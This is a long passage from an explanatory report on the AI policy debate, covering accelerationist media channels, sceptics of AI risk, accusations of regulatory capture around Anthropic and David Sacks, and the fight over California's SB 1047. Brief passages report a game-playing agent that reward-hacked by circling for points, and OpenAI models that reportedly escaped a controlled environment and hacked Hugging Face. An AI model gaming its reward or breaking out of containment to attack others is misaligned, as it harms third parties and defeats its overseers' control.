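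This text would hardly reassure its readers, since most people would be alarmed to learn that its writers do not mind if machines succeed humanity. The version that spread was milder. In the diyhpl.us transcript, Andreessen asks whether his own view, that fifty years of stagnation have made faster growth urgent, counts as e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon answers, though Andreessen's summary leaves out the post-human future. Verdon also describes e/acc as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meant partly for talented friends who he thought had become depressed from reading about AI doom. His co-founder adds that keeping the principles hard to pin down had accidentally given critics less to attack.

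The founders also had a real objection. bayeslord traced his alarm to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered what a civilisation would need if some future technology let small groups destroy it. Bostrom's answer included pervasive surveillance and much stronger global government. He was exploring a hypothesis, and bayeslord admitted to paraphrasing him heavily. But someone can take the danger seriously and still fear those measures more, and the same concern applies to safety proposals that require close monitoring of computers.

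Verdon also had money at stake. *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as a former Google engineer, and Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that his start-up, Extropic, had raised about $14 million to develop a chip for running AI models. Readers of his anonymous account had not known that. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the programmer and writer Molly White treats both e/acc and effective altruism as thin philosophical cover for the technology industry's usual impulses. That may be true of some followers, but it is hard to test, and a founder may start a chip company because he believes in the cause.

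### Who owns the channels

The firm a16z profits from AI investments and also publishes arguments against regulating AI. It published Andreessen's June essay on its website and discussed the essay on its podcast, whose page says he set out to dispel fears "both real and imagined" (*AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, 2023). a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* cites the same essay in explaining why the firm built a political programme, which now includes large donations to Leading the Future.

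Erik Torenberg, who hosts the a16z podcast, interviewed e/acc's founders in 2023 on *E36* of his own show, Upstream. a16z bought his podcast company sixteen months later, in 2025, so he was interested in accelerationists before the firm paid him. This resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled.

Investors also own parts of other outlets. *All-In*, a popular podcast, belongs to four investors, and one of them, David Sacks, kept appearing on it while he advised the White House on AI. The Free Press published a version of Andreessen's essay, and press reports in 2024 listed Andreessen and Sacks among its investors. a16z is a major investor in Substack, the newsletter service that hosts both the manifesto and the e/acc notes. But Substack also hosts many newsletters by safety advocates, so readers can infer little from an investor's stake in a platform about what its writers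 are allowed to say.

In April 2026 OpenAI bought *TBPN*, a daily talk show about the technology business that had around 70,000 viewers an episode, according to press reports. OpenAI promised the hosts editorial independence but placed the show under Chris Lehane, who runs the company's political work. Researchers could look for effects of the sale by comparing the show's guests and its coverage of OpenAI's failures in the year before and the year after. A small change would be weak evidence of independence, because the show was friendly to founders from the start.

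Build American AI is harder for an audience to recognise. It is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future and does not have to name its donors publicly. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law. *WIRED* later reported that it was also paying social media influencers, in part to present Chinese AI as a threat. American rules that require influencers to label paid posts were written for commercial products and apply less clearly to political messages, so viewers may mistake a paid opinion for an ordinary person's own. The group's message, like Kaufmann's, mostly shifts attention from the dangers of American AI to those of Chinese AI.

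Safety advocates have built their own channels. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at a research institute that depends on donations, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 *New York Times* bestseller. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to work in established newsrooms and publishes the newsletter *Transformer*. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, and it promises that donors have no say in the coverage. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that relied largely on Open Philanthropy, makes YouTube films about AI, one of which has drawn millions of views. ControlAI, a campaign group, has paid YouTube creators to carry its appeals.

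Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that this network manufactures alarm. In 2023 she estimated that effective altruists had given about half a billion dollars to groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Industry is therefore not alone in being able to afford persuasion. But the sum covers several years and includes technical research, so it overstates spending on public persuasion, much as Brulle's $900 million overstates spending on climate. Weiss-Blatt's criticism of journalism is stronger, since a newsroom that accepts a reporter whose salary comes from safety donors should expect readers to ask how that reporter chooses stories.

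AI companies also fund newsrooms. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft offered American newspapers up to $10 million in cash and credits, mainly to help them use AI. OpenAI also paid for Axios to open local newsrooms in four cities, but Axios has continued to publish counts of OpenAI's lobbying. YouTube displays view counts, but podcast owners seldom publish audited figures, so nobody can yet add up the audiences on each side.

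### Doubts older than the money

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy listed and sorted the objections to AI risk in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), before ChatGPT's release. He and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a longer survey in March 2023, three months before Andreessen's first essay. Both men think advanced AI is dangerous and treat most of the objections as errors, so their surveys are more useful for finding the objections than for judging them. The objections include that superintelligence is too distant to deserve attention, that machines cannot be conscious, that people could simply switch a dangerous system off, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind.

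Andreessen's toaster comparison is a version of the argument about consciousness, and e/acc's assurance based on thermodynamics resembles the argument about kindness. The industry did not need to invent either one. Alan Turing was already answering the argument from consciousness in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

Some early sceptics had a stake in AI and others did not. Andrew Ng was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015 when he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who ran a small bookmarking website, argued in a 2016 talk that intelligence does not by itself bring power over the world, giving the example of Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. He also compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, seven years before Andreessen called it a cult.

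The most developed independent case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they redesigned their buildings and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a hospital or bank will likewise adopt a new AI method only as fast as its staff can test it, trust it and reorganise, which leaves time to notice failures and limit what systems may do without supervision.

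Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the accelerationists on policy. Andreessen wants AI in the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and where it fails. They also severely criticise the industry's exaggerated promises. They disagree with safety advocates about whether a more capable AI could get round the slow human steps, for instance by doing the redesign itself or by acting without authorisation. If it could, the comparison with electricity would stop being useful.

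The work of honest sceptics is also what a company following the tobacco strategy would promote, because it is careful and independent and favours light regulation. The industry could therefore be following that strategy even though some sceptics are honest, and its promotion of their work is no reason to distrust them.

### Telling paid doubt from sincere doubt

Paid and sincere doubters can make identical arguments, so telling them apart requires looking at how they behave. Disclosure is the easiest behavior to check. Andreessen signs his essays, and a16z warns podcast listeners that it may hold investments in the companies discussed. But Andreessen also tells readers to discount safety researchers because they are paid, and Jacobs points out that he never examines his own motives. Verdon disclosed less by posting anonymously, as does an influencer who hides a fee. The same standard applies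 to a YouTube creator with a grant from a safety donor. Even a disclosed interest can still distort what a person believes.

How a16z responds to new evidence takes longer to judge. It reissued the podcast on the June essay with a summary saying that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced (*AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*). It also reran Horowitz and Andreessen's discussion of the manifesto on 1 January 2026, though that may only reflect holiday scheduling. A few months later, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a16z had Verdon debate Vitalik Buterin, who had made a large cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. The firm would have had little reason to invite Buterin if it only wanted to sustain doubt about AI risk.

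Narayanan and Kapoor do better on this test. In a late 2025 joint statement with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, they agreed that a strong enough AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived quickly. Safety advocates also have to account for their own failed warnings. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, then reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model.

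The last check, which Exxon failed, is whether people tell every audience the same thing. Andreessen made the same argument about stagnation to friendly accelerationists in early 2023 as he made to the public that October, which is evidence of his sincerity. What a16z tells investors in its funds would be better evidence. If the firm values a start-up on the expectation that its software will replace millions of workers, that would be hard to reconcile with Andreessen's public claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

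Researchers could use public documents to check whether Build American AI downplays risk. OpenAI's president is one of the main donors to the group's parent network, so an advertisement that called fears of AI-assisted biological weapons baseless would conflict with OpenAI's warning of February 2025. An advertisement about jobs and China would not contradict that warning, but it would not tell viewers about it.

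## The charge that safety warnings are regulatory capture

Andreessen and his allies dispute warnings about AI and accuse the people who give them of profiting from alarm, or of helping companies that do. Some critics of the technology industry, who want far more regulation than Andreessen does, accuse the same companies of using talk of catastrophe to avoid being regulated. If either group is right, the AI debate suffers from threat inflation, and the heads of some leading AI companies are partly responsible.

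### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle tried to explain why companies sometimes want costly rules. He had taken a government job in 1976 reviewing proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some companies feared he would get rid of the rules.

Yandle's explanation is named after two groups that support Sunday closing laws. Baptists campaign to shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking does harm. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists make the law respectable, and regulators are content because it is easy to administer. Nobody has to conspire, and the Baptists can be entirely sincere. Yandle thought these alliances worked best where the public was already very worried about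 a problem that a rule might seem to solve. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" argument to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He adds that the bootleggers usually win, and that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the argument a month later on a podcast his firm sponsors.

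His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but that does not show that the law caused their growth. Some of the growth came from mergers during the crisis, such as JPMorgan's purchase of Washington Mutual in 2008, and the big banks lobbied against many of the Act's rules.

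The analogy is flawed because a bootlegger profits from a closing law by ignoring it, while an AI company would have to obey the rules it asked for. The company gains only if the rules hurt its rivals more, which could easily happen with a rule that applied to everybody. If compliance cost each developer $10 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it. Anthropic would lose about 0.015 percent of its revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

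*The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, and that those firms often end up writing the rules. Dickinson makes a similar argument and adds that agencies find their own rules slow and legally risky to update, so a bad rule may outlast the technology it was written for. Yandle's theory, the fixed cost of compliance and the shortage of expertise together make a strong case that does not require any company to lie about the danger.

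The best early evidence for the charge was Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most capable models, although he said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). Licences are a familiar way to keep competitors out of a market, whatever the applicant intends.

Some who fear capture expect it to come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades. It warns instead of capture by lawyers, schools, health care providers and media companies, whose business AI threatens.

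### Sacks and Clark

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). It compares humanity to a child who sees monsters in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He claimed that some people were spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. He did not name them.

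The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) confirms that he was responding to the post about the creature.

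Clark certainly meant to frighten people, at least a little. He described himself as "deeply afraid" and said that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of awareness that it was a tool. He also recalled a boat in a video game that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about at OpenAI in 2016. The program steering the boat had learned to collect points by circling, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark sees the same problem in a chatbot trained to be helpful, since its training may reward something slightly different from what people want. Readers can examine this argument about training without deciding whether they trust Anthropic.

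Sacks could have quoted a more suspicious passage, in which Clark said that a public crisis gives policy makers "air cover for more ambitious things". Clark presented this as a reason to have good policies ready, but someone planning to exploit fear would say much the same.

Clark's proposals were modest, however. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor children's safety and users' mental health, and publish details of systems that pursue the wrong goals. He did not ask for licences. He also told his audience to spend less time explaining its theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders.

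Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that acting early could avoid the kind of restrictive regulation that nuclear power received. A week later, Amodei (2025) answered the accusation about start-ups in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that California's new law on advanced AI, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

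Most of the people who joined in had something at stake, so ignoring everyone with an interest in the outcome would have left few people to listen to. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, endorsed Sacks, himself a venture capitalist. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex".

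The two sides repeated the argument in August 2026. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, said that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and that models would have to wait for approval while China raced ahead. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. This is a good answer to the strongest version of the capture argument, because a rule can favour large companies somewhat and still be worth having. The sensible response is then to lower the burden on small companies.

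### The charge from the left

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of drawing attention to future disasters so that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns about the social effects of automated decisions. Most other industries, he says, have instead copied the tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which really could cause catastrophes, always played them down.

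The timing gives his argument some support. In spring 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that deals largely with present harms such as discrimination. That March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who signed the call observed the moratorium. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words and then praised the voluntary commitments that American companies had made.

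The rest of his evidence is weaker. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a moratorium, so we can learn little about them from its failure. The AI Act passed in 2024 with its rules on discrimination and other present harms intact, and with additional duties for the most powerful general models. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but mainly for the sake of competitiveness and simpler rules. Kayser-Bril also claims that Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imagined system of passenger capsules, to stop a high-speed railway in California, but construction of the railway began two years later. He offers no document showing that AI executives planned the diversion, and he thinks opportunism is more likely than a secret meeting.

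Yew and Judge (2025) make a more careful argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, building on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that people can write software to reduce the burden a law places on them. The designers of early file-sharing networks, for example, tried to build them so that copyright law would not apply. Wu distinguished avoiding an existing law from changing a future one, and Yew and Judge find that AI companies do both.

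Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance include Meta's encryption of Messenger. Meta presented this as protecting users' privacy, but it also means that Meta cannot read the messages, so it no longer has to deal with demands to hand them over or moderate them. Their examples of changing future law include safety tests. In 2024 Anthropic argued against overly prescriptive legislation partly because the science of testing AI was in its "nascency", and OpenAI had said something similar in 2023. Testing also lets companies voluntarily promise to add certain safeguards if a model turns out to have certain abilities. Yew and Judge think such promises direct governments towards standards the industry controls.

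They argue that officials who consider only the technologies' protective purpose will miss their effect on the law. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere. Encrypted messages, for example, are more private.

Their examples also undermine Kayser-Bril's contrast with tobacco. If AI companies say the science is too young for strict rules, they are still asking for more research. They warn about the future or ask for more evidence, depending on the subject and audience.

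### Where the two critiques part

Both groups of critics think that AI companies benefit from talking about danger and that officials rely too much on the companies' experts. Both fear that a few firms will end up with too much power. But Sacks and Andreessen think the companies want strict laws that rivals cannot afford to follow, while Kayser-Bril, Yew and Judge think the companies want to avoid strict laws.

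The disagreement is sharpest over open-source models. Andreessen thinks safety rules hurt them most, while Yew and Judge list releasing open models among the techniques companies use to win exemptions from regulation. Andreessen wants companies to build without barriers, while Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* calls for outright bans on the worst uses, strong antitrust enforcement and testing before release. Many safety advocates also want testing before release, so critics who call catastrophe a distraction sometimes support the same law as the advocates they criticize.

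A company that wants a mild national law to override stricter state laws could be accused of both regulatory capture and downplaying risk, but the two charges would usually lead us to expect different behaviour.

| | Warnings meant to shut out rivals | Warnings meant to distract from present harms | Sincere warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the company asks for | Licences, or duties on every developer | Voluntary promises, or rules for future systems only | Duties on the most capable systems |
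| Rules on present harms | Little interest either way | Opposition | No clear pattern |
| When warnings become expensive | They soften | They stop once the threat of a law has passed | They continue |

### Where the duties fall

Size thresholds are the most direct test of the first charge. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, the smallest company covered would pay at most 2 percent of its revenue, while the start-up in the earlier example would pay nothing. A company trying to eliminate small competitors would be very unlikely to propose such an exemption. The exemption also contradicts Yandle's expectation that regulators will prefer uniform rules because they are easier to enforce.

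The exemption protects small companies better than it protects serious challengers. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, and a rival growing that fast would soon cross the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars but still earn far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. They would have to comply only once they had enough customers to pay for it. Start-ups still dispute that the thresholds spare them, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, possibly because many build their products on the largest companies' models and may end up paying some of the cost of compliance.

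Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a small company with a dangerous model would escape the law. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* notes a similar weakness in thresholds based on development cost, which can miss cheaper models that are still very capable. Because the exemption spares small companies, it is good evidence against the charge of capture, but it also leaves a gap in the law's protection.

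The charge is harder to dismiss for some of Anthropic's later proposals. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that the company tries to slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones, for example by recommending stricter tests for the most advanced models. But he also supported testing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as they approach the frontier. Near the frontier, these models start to threaten Anthropic's business, and a developer that gives its model away may have little revenue to pay for the tests. The models also become more dangerous there, so the same rule would make sense to somebody who cared only about safety.

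Amodei also liked an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body resembling FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. An AI version could employ people who understand the technology, which governments struggle to do. It would also give the largest companies an obvious way to influence the rules, and critics on both sides would have good reason to ask who appointed its board.

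### Which companies want binding rules

The largest AI companies have mostly not supported strict safety laws, as they would if the whole industry were using fear to obtain them. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how companies helped shape the American government's approach to AI safety, then fought SB 1047, a narrow California bill on the most advanced models, "with all their might". When California tried again with SB 53, Anthropic was the only major developer to support it publicly, according to The Decoder. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could accept the law.

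The first charge therefore has to be about Anthropic, as Sacks's original accusation was. But it is hard to identify a rival that SB 53 hurts. The law makes large developers publish their safety procedures and exempts start-ups. Anthropic had been publishing its own since 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the law passed, so compliance was cheap for all three.

The second charge, that catastrophic risk is a distraction, fits the industry's general conduct better, since most large companies prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules. However, it does not explain how they get voluntary commitments instead. In the news stories that Birhane and colleagues coded, the most common arguments against regulation concerned innovation and red tape rather than catastrophe. Some of the loudest opponents of AI rules, including Andreessen, deny that the catastrophic risk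 is real. In a survey experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, people who read about catastrophe remained worried about present harms, although that does not show how ministers divide their time.

Experts on AI policy also seem to worry more about weak rules than about strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture by the industry. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that emphasised some goals too heavily over others. This last concern could include the complaint that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to discrimination or privacy. They most often mentioned agenda-setting as the industry's channel of influence.

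| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers reflect what a small group of experts had noticed or feared, so they don't measure how often each channel changes a law. Still, the experts' priorities are a problem for Andreessen's theory, because these experts study capture professionally and mostly expected it to produce too little regulation.

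The accusation of capture can itself serve a company's interests. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses that term for cases in which industry complains of capture to defeat regulation. An investor in start-ups who opposes all AI rules gains from persuading people who distrust big business that every rule favours it. Readers therefore have reason to check the investor's claim against the bill, as they would with any other interested party.

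### Whether warnings continue when they are expensive

The May 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence that committed its signatories to nothing, so signing it is weak evidence of sincerity. Amodei has gone on warning for more than three years since then. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it.

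Some of Anthropic's positions have made the White House hostile to it and led the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk, which can lose a company government work. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in that dispute in March 2026. The dispute was over military uses of Anthropic's models, so it shows that the company will risk losing a customer over some principles, but not that its warnings about extinction are sincere.

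Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold between October 2025 and August 2026, partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. A sceptic could say that its safety warnings have never cost it enough to test anyone's commitment, or that they helped sales by making the product sound powerful. Sales figures cannot settle whether either explanation is right, since nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold if Amodei had kept quiet. Amodei has also put some of his own money behind his views. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reports the gift, which is substantial but small for the head of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May.

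The proposals of summer 2026 are a better test of the charge because they could erase the leading companies' lead. According to Amodei, the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" envisions slowing the very best models without holding back developers who are catching up, at least in the form Anthropic prefers. If a company twelve months ahead of its nearest rival worked at half speed for a year while the rival worked at full speed, its lead would shrink to six months, which a company using fear to protect its position would not want.

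If the slowdown applied to everyone, the lead would stay at twelve months, and the leading companies would also save money on the race. Economists call an agreement between competitors to produce less a cartel, the word Andreessen used in 2023. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asked for industry coordination on the pace of progress, global cooperation, and outside evaluators placed inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and Musk posted "Dario is right". Whether this is a safety measure or a cartel depends on unsettled details, above all whether the limits would bind companies that are still behind.

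Anthropic promised to accept outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could find embarrassing things, so the companies risk more with this promise than with another open letter, if they keep it and the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. The pause was expensive, but a company whose models have just attacked another business has reasons besides principle to be careful.

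The White House accord, which six companies signed later that September, committed them to much less. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and no court can enforce it. Because it is not a law, it doesn't support the claim that companies want laws to crush their rivals. It fits the critique from the left fairly well, since the companies warned of enormous dangers and ended up with voluntary standards. But Trump had repeatedly refused to restrict AI, so a voluntary accord may have been all that was on offer. Meta and Nvidia also signed it, though neither had been prominent among those warning of catastrophe.

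### Motive and truth

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it does not make the danger less likely. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some AI danger is serious. She believes an executive with nothing to gain would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were serious and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so his warning should raise her estimate to 67 percent. She believes an executive who profits from alarm would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were serious and 80 percent of the time if it were not, so his warning alone should raise her estimate only from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

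Her suspicion removes nearly all the value of the second warning, which leaves her about where she started. Dropping to 5 percent because she dislikes the man's motives would be a mistake, since he would probably have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real. Reassurance from an investor who profits when people are calm about AI should be discounted in the same way. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a hostile opinion article in the Washington Examiner, asks only for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motivations, which is fair.

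Andreessen writes that it is not enough to identify the people who warn about AI risk and question their motives, and that their arguments should be considered on the merits, although he questions their motives again a few paragraphs later. The merits rest on evidence that does not depend on the speaker, such as safety tests that outsiders can repeat, and on the judgement of researchers with no product to sell.

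Motive matters more for remedies than for warnings, because the details of a rule determine who pays for it, and a company with a stake in the rule will know those details better than a legislator. A reader can accept Clark's warning and still oppose a regulator funded by AI companies, or think the warning foolish and still want those companies to publish their test results.

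## Case studies of four fights over AI laws

Individual bills are better evidence of whether the industry gets the laws it wants than lobbying totals or counts of quotations, which cannot establish this. Outsiders can read a bill's text, compare it with what each side claimed, and see who won. In four of the best-known American fights, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the U.S. Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025.

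### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters involving the most powerful AI models. The final version (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train, and versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), these models were just beyond the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-4.

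The bill required a developer to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut its model down. The developer also had to pay for an outside audit every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count, so the bill already contained a version of the marginal-risk test that Martin Casado of a16z wanted.

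Supporters of SB 1047 included Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. It then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Google, Meta, OpenAI, a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying state officials about SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

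The most notorious claim, made by founders in a letter organised by Y Combinator, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports. Drafts of the bill did require developers to certify certain documents under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which compared four of the opponents' claims with successive drafts, points out that perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be false. A developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

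Other opponents' versions of the claim varied in strength. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang, which was as wrong as the letter. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned only that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could lead to jail, which was true if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument, that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates useless. Wiener replaced the perjury clause with ordinary civil penalties later that month. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a newsletter article hostile to the bill, conceded that the criminal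 liability was gone.

a16z's letter also contained the fullest case that the bill would hurt start-ups. The firm called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because young AI companies routinely exceeded it, and pointed to start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. Raising $100 million is not the same as spending it on training one model. The letter named three existing models that had probably passed a lower computing limit, the one for adjusted models, and all three came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. a16z further claimed that the bill applied to anybody who modified a covered model, whatever the cost, which Brookings attributes to a misreading of the word "developer". Under the final text, a start-up that made small changes to Meta's model would have had no developer's duties.

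Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly. If Meta had feared that a jury would think it careless to release a powerful model for anyone to download, it might have stopped doing so, and start-ups would have lost a free product. Brookings accepts that the bill could have made some open releases harder, since people can remove the safeguards from such models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Another disputed claim was that a compulsory "kill switch" would end open-source AI because developers cannot shut down copies they no longer control. Brookings finds the bill's text ambiguous on this point. Wiener's final amendments limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

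These claims probably changed the bill. One was that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use. The draft asked for "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean certainty, but Brookings thinks the misreading helped persuade legislators to replace that standard with the more familiar "reasonable care". The biggest concession came from a different kind of criticism. At Anthropic's request, Wiener removed the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before any harm was imminent, which Brookings says significantly weakened the bill.

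Claims also gained authority as they passed from one opponent to another. Lovely's *Lies and deception* recounts that Pelosi cited the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress, whose statements contained errors about the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. Lovely supported the bill, but the sequence is easy to confirm from the public letters. Brookings checked only opponents' claims, so its article cannot show that supporters were more accurate.

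The state Senate had passed an early version 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the final one with 48 votes out of 80, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave reasons that were nearly the opposite of the industry's. a16z had said the bill covered too many developers, while Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

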